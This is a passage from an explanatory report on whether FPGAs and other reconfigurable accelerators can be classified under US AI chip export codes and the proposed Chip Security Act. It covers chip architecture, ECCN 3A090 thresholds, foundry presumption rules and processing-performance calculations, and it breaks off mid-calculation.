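# Whether FPGAs and Reconfigurable Accelerators Can Be Brought Under AI Chip Governance Mandates

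## FPGAs, reconfigurable accelerators and hardware mandates

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a computer chip whose logic circuits the buyer can configure and reconfigure after manufacture by loading a design file, whereas most chips have fixed circuits when they leave the factory. It contains many small logic elements and wiring that can connect them, and the loaded design determines whether it works as, for example, a radar processor or a neural-network accelerator. Reconfigurable accelerators are a broader category, covering any accelerator whose data paths the user can rearrange after sale. These include FPGAs as well as chips built from larger, ready-made arithmetic units.

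The idea dates from 1984, when Ross Freeman founded Xilinx on it, according to *Adaptive Computing Technology Overview*, a paper from AMD, the US chipmaker that now owns Xilinx. The paper says that designing a complex custom chip can cost several hundred million dollars, which only large sales can recoup. FPGA buyers avoid that cost but get a chip that does the same job less efficiently. The FPGA market is small, roughly $10 billion against about $697 billion for all semiconductors, but the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* finds FPGAs in F-35 fighters, Javelin missiles, 5G equipment, cars and most of Microsoft's Azure data centres. A single model often stays in production for five to twenty-five years.

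Rules for AI chips developed around graphics processing units (GPUs) rather than FPGAs. The rules select chips by peak arithmetic speed, and some proposals would also require those chips to have security features. Both steps are simplest when the manufacturer fixes a chip's circuits before selling it.

### How an FPGA works

The programmable part of an FPGA, its fabric, consists of lookup tables, registers and switchable wiring. A lookup table is a tiny memory whose input signals select which stored bit it outputs. Any logical function of *n* inputs can be written as a list of 2ⁿ answers, so a table that stores the list can implement any such function, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. A two-input table that holds the bits 0, 0, 0, 1 is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Overwriting the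 bits with 0, 1, 1, 0 turns the same piece of silicon into an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ. Tables in AMD's chips typically have six inputs and so store 64 bits. A register beside the table holds one bit from one clock tick to the next, which lets a circuit keep a state and work in step.

The tables and registers sit in blocks within a grid of wiring tracks, a layout that *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) calls "island-style". Switchboxes sit where the tracks cross, and further stored bits open or close their switches. A complete circuit in the fabric is therefore a long string of bits that fill the tables and set the switches. Makers package these elements differently. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD block with eight six-input tables and sixteen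 registers, and an Altera block that splits one eight-input table into smaller functions and also has two adders and four registers.

Using fabric for functions that nearly every customer needs is wasteful, so makers also put hard blocks on the chip. These are circuits fixed at manufacture, and they include multipliers, memories, memory controllers, high-speed transceivers and often whole Arm processors. The owner can choose a hard block's operating mode and which wires lead to it, but cannot change the circuit inside.

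An engineer describes the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, or writes C++ that a tool translates. The chip maker's software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's tables, registers and hard blocks and the connections among them. The software then assigns each item a position on a specific chip model and picks the tracks that join them. The result is a configuration file, or bitstream (the Atlantic Council prefers "gateware"). Most FPGAs hold their settings in memory that empties when the power goes off, so at every start a hard block called the configuration controller receives the file, checks it and loads it into the fabric.

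An FPGA's owner can replace the whole design or swap one region while the rest of the chip keeps running. Forcha and colleagues note that cloud operators rely on swapping regions to share one FPGA among tenants. NASA's Perseverance rover has a vision processor built on an FPGA, and AMD points out that engineers could have sent it new circuits during the eight-month flight to Mars.

### One multiplier, built twice

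Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's running time, up to 90 percent according to a figure cited in *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026). It consists of many small multiplications and additions, often on 8-bit numbers, so an 8-bit multiplier is a good example of what an AI chip contains.

The crudest way to build a multiplier from lookup tables is to store every answer. Two 8-bit inputs make 65,536 possible pairs, each with a 16-bit product, so this takes just over a million bits, or 16,384 six-input tables. Design tools use a method closer to long multiplication on paper, multiplying one number by each bit of the other, shifting the rows and adding them up along fast carry circuits next to the tables. Vakili, Vaziri and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Low-Cost Approximate Multiplier for FPGAs using Dynamic Reconfiguration*, counted the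 tables needed on an AMD Kintex UltraScale+ chip when the design software was set not to use the hard multipliers. AMD's standard exact design took 69 tables for signed numbers and 82 for unsigned ones. Their own design, which tolerates small errors, needed 25 tables for signed numbers and lowered the accuracy of four image-recognition networks by 0.29 percent on average. The same fabric can therefore hold nearly three times as many approximate signed multipliers as exact ones. Any rule that counts multipliers has to account for the fact that the number a piece of fabric contains depends on the design chosen.

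Built in a hard block, the multiplier uses no lookup tables for its arithmetic. The block's width is fixed, though, and it rarely fits. One older AMD block multiplies a 25-bit number by an 18-bit number, so a single 8-bit multiplication leaves most of it idle. *Towards Accurate and Efficient Sub-8-Bit Integer Training* (2024) shows how to pack two 8-bit multiplications, or four 4-bit ones, into that block at once. The arithmetic behind such packing is simple when two products share a factor. For unsigned numbers *a*, *b* and *c*,

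(*a* × 2¹⁶ + *b*) × *c* = *ac* × 2¹⁶ + *bc*,

and since *bc* never needs more than 16 bits, the two products come out side by side without overlapping.

Newer blocks have a mode for this kind of work. The multiplier in AMD's Versal chips multiplies a 27-bit number by a 24-bit one, and AMD's *DSP Primitives* describes a setting in which it acts as three smaller multipliers whose results the block adds. Altera's Stratix 10 NX has "tensor blocks" that each do thirty 8-bit multiplications at a time, in three groups of ten. According to Taka, the AI Engines on some Versal chips, small processors beside the fabric, can each do up to 128 per clock cycle. The more of its arithmetic a chip does in blocks like these, the more its speed depends on the silicon rather than the configuration file.

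### How much the maker fixes

Chips differ widely in how much the maker decides before sale. The owner decides more for chips lower in this table.

| Kind of chip | What the maker fixes | What the owner sets after sale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-function chip | The circuits and the task | Minor settings | A video-decoding chip |
| GPU | All circuits, number formats and data paths | The instructions | Nvidia H100 |
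| Array of coarse arithmetic units | The units and the possible links between them | Each unit's instructions and the routes data takes | The neural processor in AMD's Ryzen AI chips |
| FPGA with hard AI engines | The engines and other hard blocks | The engines' instructions, the routes and all circuits in the fabric | AMD Versal AI Core |
| Plain FPGA | Smaller hard blocks, such as multipliers and memories | All circuits in the fabric | AMD Kintex UltraScale+ |

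Owners can program both GPUs and FPGAs after sale, but an FPGA's configuration file determines which circuits exist, while a GPU's program only changes the sequence of instructions run on circuits the maker has fixed. To multiply two numbers, a GPU fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the numbers to a multiplier and stores the result. On an FPGA, the numbers arrive on wires, pass through the multiplier and go on to whatever circuit the designer put next. "There is no instruction decode, no instruction fetch happening," the engineer Aman Arora says in ASU News' *AI is outgrowing its hardware*.

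The distinction between configuring circuits and running a program is less clear in practice. Engineers can build a processor out of FPGA fabric and then run instructions on it, as Microsoft did with its Brainwave design for neural networks. In that case the owner has set both the circuits and the program.

Hard AI engines also blur the distinction between FPGAs and GPUs. *Real Time FPGA Based Transformers & VLMs for Vision Tasks* (2025) calls them "fixed-function", which is misleading. The Versal chip that Taka studied, the VC1902, has a grid of 400 engines, each a processor that runs programs written in C or C++. Like a GPU, each engine has fixed circuits but can be programmed for different tasks. Such a chip combines an array of these GPU-like processors with an ordinary FPGA, connected by an interface. The tensor blocks of the Stratix 10 NX, by contrast, run no instructions of their own.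 They replace the usual multipliers inside the FPGA fabric, so the configuration file determines what feeds them.

Coarse-grained arrays have a grid of processors but no programmable logic fabric. AMD's Ryzen AI chips for personal computers include one, with 32 processors in the second generation, and the user configures the switches that move data among them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Programmable Chips Evolve For Shifting Needs*, Andy Nightingale of the chip-design firm Arteris says that coarse-grained arrays as a class fall between FPGAs and GPUs and are still experimental, though AMD's product suggests that at least one type is past that stage.

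People in the field rank chips' flexibility differently because the word has two meanings. The Atlantic Council puts ordinary processors at the flexible end of its scale because they handle the widest variety of tasks, and it puts FPGAs in the middle. Venkat Yadavalli of Altera tells Semiconductor Engineering that FPGAs are the most flexible because the customer can change the fabric, the inputs and the outputs. Yadavalli's meaning is the relevant one for a rule about hardware. A GPU can run almost any program, but every program runs on circuits that its maker designed and a regulator could have inspected.

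### The makers and their products

AMD, one of the two companies that lead the FPGA market, bought Xilinx in 2022. It sells Xilinx's chips as the UltraScale+ families, which include Zynq devices with added Arm processors, and the newer Versal line. It also sells products containing these chips, such as Alveo cards for data-centre servers and small Kria modules for cameras and robots. According to AMD, AI Engines are an option in three Versal series: AI Core, AI Edge and Premium. A customs officer therefore cannot tell from the name Versal alone whether a chip has hundreds of these hard AI processors or none.

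Altera, the other leader, was founded in 1983 and went public in 1988, and Intel bought it in 2015 (*Intel Waves Farewell to Its Majority Stake in FPGA Giant Altera*). The investment firm Silver Lake completed its purchase of 51 percent in September 2025, and Intel kept 49 percent. A year later Altera filed confidentially for a US stock-market listing, and Chen (2026), in *Altera confidentially files for US IPO*, still described it as backed by both. Its main product lines are Stratix and the newer Agilex. The Agilex 5 chips have multiplier blocks adapted for AI. On October 28, 2026, the company unveiled Agilex 2X, which Furrier (2026), in *Altera unveils Agilex 2X, betting on AI developers to expand programmable computing*, presents as a bid for AI developers.

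Smaller US makers include Lattice, Microchip and Achronix. China has Anlogic, Gowin and Pango, all with state support. The Atlantic Council reports that Pango has become Huawei's largest FPGA supplier.

### Export codes and governance mandates

The US Commerce Department classifies sensitive goods for export by a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics, A for physical equipment and components, and 090 for the particular entry. An exporter compares the product with the text of each entry. The matching entry, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a licence. The entry for AI chips relies mainly on total processing performance, a calculated figure for peak arithmetic speed.

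An ECCN governs a chip's sale but places no requirements on its design. A governance mandate would legally require makers of a defined class of AI chips to build in or attach security features. The US Chip Security Act calls such a feature a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. If lawmakers define the class by ECCN, a chip's export code also determines whether its maker must provide the feature.

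*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, gives the clearest account of what the features might do. Location verification would let owners prove that their chips have not gone to a forbidden country. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply shows that the chip is near. Offline licensing would prevent a chip from operating without a valid cryptographic licence. Encrypted links between chips could show which ones work together and limit how many do. Other mechanisms could report how much computing a training run used without exposing the data.

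All of these depend on some part of the chip that the owner cannot rewrite or bypass, and O'Gara and colleagues want that part to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. A GPU maker can put a check at a point that every program must pass through. An FPGA maker can also put a check in a hard block, but the customer designs the circuit that does the computation and decides what it connects to.

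FPGAs and other reconfigurable accelerators raise two questions. The first is whether a mandate based on peak speed covers them at all, since their peak speed may depend on a file loaded after the sale. The second is whether the required features would work if the mandate does cover them, since the fixed part of the chip would have to control a circuit that the chip's maker has never seen.

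## When an FPGA counts as a covered AI chip in law

A covered chip is one that meets a rule's definition and is therefore subject to its requirements. US export regulations contain several definitions that an FPGA might meet, each with its own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Chip Security Act would use some of these ECCNs to determine which exported products must have a security mechanism, but would also add some products and exclude others. An FPGA could therefore need an export licence without being required to have a security mechanism.

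### The older entry for programmable logic

ECCN 3A001 covers a range of advanced electronic components. Its paragraph a.7 covers field-programmable logic devices, the export rules' term for FPGAs and simpler related devices. An FPGA falls under a.7 if it has more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, which are connections that use one wire per signal, or if its serial transceivers can together carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. Sixteen transceivers running at 32 gigabits per second are enough to meet the second test.

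Both tests measure how much data can enter and leave the chip. That makes sense for a radar or a network monitor, which has to take in many signals at once, but AI performance depends far more on how many multiplications the chip can do. If a maker doubled the multipliers in an FPGA and left the pins and transceivers alone, neither figure would change. An FPGA with 720 inputs and outputs and no hard multipliers would meet the first test but be a poor AI chip.

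Classification under 3A001.a.7 therefore gives almost no indication of whether an FPGA belongs in an AI mandate, and the Chip Security Act does not list the plain 3A001.a.7 code.

### The entry for AI chips

ECCN 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain speeds, and a note to the entry lists the kinds of chip it includes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gives the text of the note in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The list runs from GPUs to "adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices (FPLDs), and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs)". This weakens an argument that an FPGA maker could make from the words "digital processing units" alone, that empty fabric has no processing unit until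 a customer loads one.

The list in 3A090 names both FPGAs and "adaptive processors", and AMD calls its Versal chips "adaptive". Reconfigurable accelerators without FPGA fabric, such as coarse-grained arrays, fit under "neural processors" or "co-processors/accelerators". A chip is therefore not exempt from 3A090 just because the customer configures it.

A listed chip is covered only if it also meets the performance thresholds in entry 3A090, which use two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is peak arithmetic speed weighted by the bit length of the numbers, so a TPP of 4800 corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced-process logic. Paragraph 3A090.a is the stricter one, and 3A090.b covers chips that fall somewhat below its thresholds. For chips with a TPP under 4800, a note makes coverage also depend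 on the market the chip is intended for.

| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |
| 1600 to 4800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Outside 3A090 |
| 2400 to 4800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| 1600 to 2400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| Any lower combination | | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |

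A hypothetical FPGA with a TPP of 2000 and a performance density of 4 is outside 3A090 if its maker designs and sells it for mobile-phone base stations. It becomes a 3A090.b chip if the maker starts advertising it for data-centre servers. Above a TPP of 4800, the intended market no longer affects the classification, though a chip that is not for data centres may qualify for a licence exception.

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use to supply data to their multipliers. Some large FPGAs have this memory in the same package, but 3A090.c does not cover them because it excludes packages that combine the memory with a logic chip whose dominant function is processing.

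### Encryption and the .z codes

Many FPGAs have neither a 3A001 nor a 3A090 code. An FPGA with encryption circuits among its hard blocks can instead fall under ECCN 5A002, which covers products that use encryption to keep data secret. A reply on Altera's customer forum, *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category*, gives 5A002 as the code for one Agilex 5 part, along with the number of the Commerce Department review that classified it. The customer had asked which branch of the encryption licence exception applied. According to the reply, Altera's ordering database does not hold that detail, which is in the government's record of the review.

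An export code for encryption doesn't show whether a product is also a fast AI chip. Under the .z paragraphs, a product that belongs under another entry but also meets the 3A090 performance parameters gets a code ending in .z. An FPGA that meets both the old pin or transceiver test and the 3A090 parameters is classified as 3A001.z. An FPGA with encryption that meets those parameters is 5A002.z, or 5A992.z if it counts as a mass-market encryption product. Computers and circuit boards that contain a chip above the limits have their own entry, 4A090, which matters because many data-centre FPGAs leave the factory already mounted on cards.

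According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip that the data-centre note excludes from 3A090 is also excluded from the .z paragraphs. If the hypothetical base-station FPGA above had encryption circuits, it would therefore be classified under 5A002 rather than 5A002.z.

Altera's forum reply gives the classification as 5A002 without a sub-paragraph, so only the part's arithmetic performance can settle its status. Searching product lists for "3A090" to find FPGAs covered by an AI mandate will miss chips classified under a .z sub-paragraph, while searching for "5A002" will return many chips that have encryption but little AI performance.

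### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The most developed text of the mandate is Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the Chip Security Act to the House's annual defence bill. It defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as one classified under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z or related .z codes, "or other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported products in this class to have a mechanism for checking for illegal diversion. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States. It would fall on the company that designs a chip, not on the foundry that manufactures it for that company.

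The codes cover FPGAs that the export rules already treat as AI chips. They do not include plain 3A001.a.7 or plain 5A002, so neither a large number of pins nor an encryption circuit would trigger the mandate. The exclusions and the phrase about equivalent items raise harder questions.

#### Chips that are not for data centres

The bill excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This exclusion is broader than the similar note in 3A090 because it applies at any speed. An FPGA with a TPP of 5000 that its maker sells only for radar would have a 3A090.a code and could need a licence, but it would not need a security mechanism.

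Most FPGAs have many markets, and the same model may go into a base station, a radar or a server. Neither the regulation nor the bill requires data centres to be the main market, and the word "or" makes marketing sufficient by itself. Read literally, the test covers an FPGA whose product page recommends it for data-centre acceleration, even if nine in ten buyers use it for something else.

AMD's Alveo server cards are easy to classify, but the chips on them are harder. AMD also sells bare FPGAs from the same families to makers of all kinds of equipment, and it is unclear under both the export rule and the bill whether advertising the card counts as marketing the chip on it. A maker could exploit this by selling the same chip under two part numbers and advertising only one for data centres. Under the export rule, this would work only below a TPP of 4800. Under the bill, it would work for a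 chip of any speed, unless Commerce decided that a common design was enough to cover both.

Another provision in the same text points to a narrower class than the definition, which is not limited to AI. Under this provision, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms for products not designed or marketed for "artificial intelligence datacenter use". The difference matters for FPGAs because cloud companies use many of them for networking and storage. A fast FPGA on a network card is plainly for data centres, but perhaps not for AI. The best reading of the two provisions is that Commerce would have no duty to cover such a card but might still have the power to. The bill would also require Commerce to keep revising the definition so that only data-centre products remain in it, which gives FPGA makers an opportunity to argue for exemptions by product line.

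#### Processors and network switches

The bill also excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs or similar products, but an FPGA maker would have a weak case for claiming this exclusion. ECCN 3A001 lists microprocessors and programmable logic in separate paragraphs, so an FPGA doesn't count as a microprocessor under the export rules just because it includes Arm processors, as many do, or has a processor built from its programmable logic.

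The exclusion for network switches covers chips "whose dominant function is routing traffic over a computing network". This suits a fixed switch chip, whose circuits do little else. An FPGA can also route traffic if its owner loads a switching design, but the owner can later replace that design with one that runs a neural network. Commerce would have to classify the FPGA at export, before the final owner has chosen a design. If Commerce treated the first configuration file as the chip's dominant function, an exporter could ship any FPGA as a network switch. Commerce would therefore have good reason to apply the exclusion only to chips whose function the maker has fixed.

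#### "Functionally equivalent" items below the thresholds

The phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" must cover some chips that the listed codes do not. A data-centre chip that reaches the 3A090 thresholds already has one of those codes, so the phrase would add very little unless it also covered some chips below the thresholds.

The history of the controls suggests that these would be chips that fall just outside the thresholds. In the January 2025 rule that the text above corrects, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that after it imposed its first AI chip controls in October 2022, it learned of other chips with nearly comparable capability for training AI models. It changed the thresholds a year later to restrict them. The phrase in the bill would let Commerce apply the mandate to the next such chips without first rewriting 3A090.

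It is less certain how far below the thresholds the mandate could reach. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar in kind to the items before them, and the listed items all have, or contain chips with, very high arithmetic performance. An FPGA with a tenth of that performance can run some of the same neural networks more slowly. If doing the same kind of work were enough to qualify, the mandate would cover almost any data-centre accelerator, and the thresholds in 3A090 would lose their purpose.

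The word "functionally" is also hard to apply to FPGAs. Commerce could judge an FPGA by its hard blocks, by the fastest AI design published for it, or by the design a particular customer intends to load. These methods could produce very different results, and the bill does not specify which to use.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" could realistically cover an FPGA that falls just short of 3A090 and whose maker advertises it for AI in data centres. The data-centre exclusion would already exempt a small FPGA for cameras or cars. A company that disagreed with Commerce would have limited means to fight the decision, because the bill applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. In practice, the reach of the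 phrase would depend mostly on the regulations Commerce wrote.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Huizenga's text, dated June 28, attached it to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it attracts measures that might not pass alone. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

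On November 18, Rehman (2026) described the Act in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as part of those negotiations and expected the final text in December. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but later news also shows that chip measures were under consideration. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, calls this Scott's first such signal and a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the defence package. Scott's committee handles export controls in the Senate, so his opposition could have been a serious obstacle. But the Political Wire report does not name the bills, and support for a slate does not guarantee that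 any one of them will be in the final text.

The definition of a covered product could also change before a final vote. If Congress enacted the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to it on possible mechanisms after 210 days, propose regulations after 270 and issue a final rule by the end of 2027. FPGA makers would have most of that year to argue about which of their products are for data centres.

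### The presumption at the foundry

One existing rule treats many FPGAs as AI chips before anyone has measured their performance. AMD and most other FPGA companies design chips but pay a foundry to make them, and a separate company may then package and test them. Before 2025, the foundry relied heavily on the designer to say how fast a chip would be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that this was unsafe because foundries find it hard to work out a chip's performance from its design file, and their contracts may forbid them to try. A customer could also have a foundry make a chip below the limits and then pay a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds them. The bureau had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090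 thresholds. It therefore turned to the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which are easier to verify.

Since January 31, 2025, a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process must start by presuming that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The same applies to chips made on any process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. This matters for FPGAs in the middle of the performance range, because the foundry cannot release one simply on a customer's assurance that it will go into telephone equipment. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so AMD or a distributor that exports the finished chip classifies it in the ordinary way.

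AMD's UltraScale+ and Versal chips and Altera's Agilex chips all come from processes this advanced. At the factory gate, then, even a small modern FPGA with a handful of multipliers is legally an AI chip until someone shows otherwise. The January 2025 rule gave three ways to do so:

- An approved or authorised designer supplies a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density that puts it outside 3A090.a.
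- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor limit.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text leaves out 2028, apparently by oversight.

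#### Why transistor counts suit FPGAs badly

Transistor count is a poor proxy for the AI performance of an FPGA. A six-input lookup table stores 64 bits, which take nearly 400 transistors at about six per bit, and the switches in the wiring add many more. The customer may use that table as a single AND gate, which takes about six transistors on a fixed chip. An FPGA can therefore have as many transistors as a powerful GPU but only a small fraction of its arithmetic speed.

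The Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P, which Xilinx launched in 2019, is a good example. It has about 35 billion transistors on a 16-nanometre process, so the transistor routes would not release it at the present limit of 30 billion. Yet it has few multipliers for its size, because its main purpose is to imitate other chips during their design. The rule also lets a foundry estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the highest transistor density the process can achieve. The bureau admits that the result may be well above the true number, so a chip just below the limit could be counted as above it. For edge cases the foundry can use design software to make a closer estimate.

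Whether a large FPGA is covered therefore depends on its designer's legal status. The bureau's original list of approved designers has 33 names, including AMD and Intel but not Altera, Lattice, Microchip or Achronix. AMD can release even a chip like the VU19P with its own data sheet. Altera belonged to Intel when the list appeared but has since been sold to Silver Lake. Because the bureau reviews a listing again after a change of ownership, Altera could hardly rely on Intel's approval now.

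An unlisted company can count as authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly belong to the main export-control agreements. It must also have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and it must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to Commerce. The unlisted US makers appear to qualify, so the immediate burden on them is paperwork. But the status is temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for full approval, and it loses the status 180 days after applying. A maker that applied on the last day would need approval by the end of June 2027. Otherwise, its largest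 FPGAs could need a licence to leave the foundry, even if they are slow at AI.

#### What changed on November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It kept the approved and authorised routes but narrowed the two that rely on transistor counts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the availability of those two routes now depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

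이 (2026) reports in the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that both transistor routes are now closed to designers located or headquartered in the countries of concern on three US lists, which include China and Russia. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-backed companies from setting up a front in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

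| FPGA designer | How a foundry could overcome the presumption before November 19, 2026 | How it can do so now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as AMD | Designer's data sheet or a low transistor count | No change |
| Authorised, as unlisted US makers can be | Designer's data sheet or a low transistor count | No change, but the designer must apply for approval by December 31 |
| Neither, in a country not on the new list | A low transistor count | No change |
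| Neither, with its location or parent in a listed country | A low transistor count | It cannot, unless the designer gains approval |

The last row affects small FPGAs as well as large ones. A start-up in Singapore with a 12-nanometre FPGA of two billion transistors could previously have relied on its transistor count. It now needs approval, or its foundry needs a licence. Chinese FPGA makers such as Anlogic, Gowin and Pango cannot apply for approval, because the bureau does not accept applications from companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, which include China. Any FPGA they order on an advanced process is now presumed to be an AI chip and needs a licence. They can still order FPGAs made with older planar transistors, such as those of 28-nanometre processes, because the presumption does not apply to these chips at any transistor count.

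The November rule also changed the licence requirements for FPGAs that meet the AI thresholds. It formally ended the worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Covered chips still need a licence for export to the three groups of countries of concern. They now also need one for export to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports the sale.

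A further licence requirement applies to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster explain, it covers chips under 3A090 and 4A090 and the related .z codes once the customers' access exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to 2,500 chips at 4800 each. It applies to FPGAs with any of those codes. An operator that buys only FPGAs with plain 3A001 or 5A002 codes does not need the licence, however many it installs.

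## How processing performance is counted on a chip without fixed arithmetic

Whether an FPGA gets one of the AI-chip codes depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is easy to calculate for a GPU because the maker knows how many multipliers the chip has and how fast they run. An FPGA's hard multipliers are just as easy to count, but its owner can build more multipliers from the fabric. For most FPGAs, this matters less than one might expect. For very large fabrics and unusual number formats, the rules allow more than one answer.

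### The formulas

The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 define TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, where one operation computes *A* × *B* + *C*. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets normally count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, therefore, one can take the speed from a datasheet and multiply it by the bit length. Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

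Under the notes, TPP is based on the chip's highest theoretical rate, which is taken to be the highest rate the maker claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip can multiply numbers of several bit lengths, the length that gives the highest TPP counts. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts, so multiplying an 8-bit number by a 4-bit number is an 8-bit operation.

Many AI chips can also skip some multiplications by zero, which makers call sparse arithmetic. Nvidia advertises the H100 as twice as fast on suitable sparse data, but TPP uses the dense figure, which is the speed without skipping.

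The second formula is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

The area is in square millimetres and includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Stacked memory does not count towards the area, but the separate transceiver dies in some FPGA packages do if they have non-planar transistors.

This measure favours FPGAs because their fabric takes up a lot of area and adds little arithmetic. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density of 3.2 needed for 3A090 only if its logic covers 500 square millimetres or less. At a TPP of 2,400, the required density is 1.6, which a chip can reach with up to 1,500 square millimetres of logic. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 doesn't meet the threshold at any density, so an FPGA maker has to check the TPP first.

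The original entry, from October 2022, distinguished processors that execute instructions from simpler computational units, a category that would suit an FPGA's multipliers. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the entry's four sub-paragraphs with a single measure, partly to simplify the calculation. The change also removed the text that came closest to explaining how to count the performance of a chip that runs no program.

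### The argument that an FPGA has no TPP

An FPGA maker could argue that TPP is undefined for its products because the calculation requires a fixed number of arithmetic units, and the customer decides how many to configure from the fabric. The chip's peak speed would then not be set until after the sale, so the maker could not use it to classify the chip beforehand.

Processing performance can be counted without a fixed number of arithmetic units. The notes require the highest possible rate, and a chip can have one before anyone loads a design, because its lookup tables and wiring limit how many extra multipliers the fabric can become. The customer's design determines how much of that maximum is achieved, just as a badly written program may use only a small part of a GPU's peak.

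A better version of the argument is that the maximum exists but is unknown. It depends on the smallest multiplier that any engineer could design, and engineers keep finding smaller ones. The approximate multiplier that Vakili and colleagues published in 2023 needs 25 lookup tables instead of 69. If it counts, its discovery raised the theoretical peak of every compatible FPGA already on sale, with no change to the silicon. It may not count, because its answer sometimes differs slightly from *A* × *B*, but someone could also find a smaller exact design.

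How serious this is depends on how much the fabric could add.

### Counting one chip three ways

AMD's Versal AI Core VC1902 is a good test because it has all the relevant parts: 400 AI Engines, 1,968 hard multiplier blocks and 899,840 lookup tables.

#### Hard blocks only

Each AI Engine can do 128 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle. At 1.3 gigahertz, the 400 engines reach

400 × 128 × 2 × 1.3 billion = 133 trillion operations per second,

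which is a TPP of 1,065.

The multiplier blocks run at up to about 1.15 gigahertz. When each block is used as three 8-bit multipliers, they add 13.6 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 109. At their full width of 27 bits, they do a third as many operations, but each operation counts for more, and the TPP is 122. The higher figure applies under the rule on several bit lengths. The hard blocks together have a TPP of 1,187.

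#### Hard blocks and fabric

An exact 8-bit multiplier takes 69 lookup tables, and adding each product to a running total takes roughly 24 more, for a total of about 93. The VC1902's fabric could therefore hold about 9,700 such circuits if they filled it completely.

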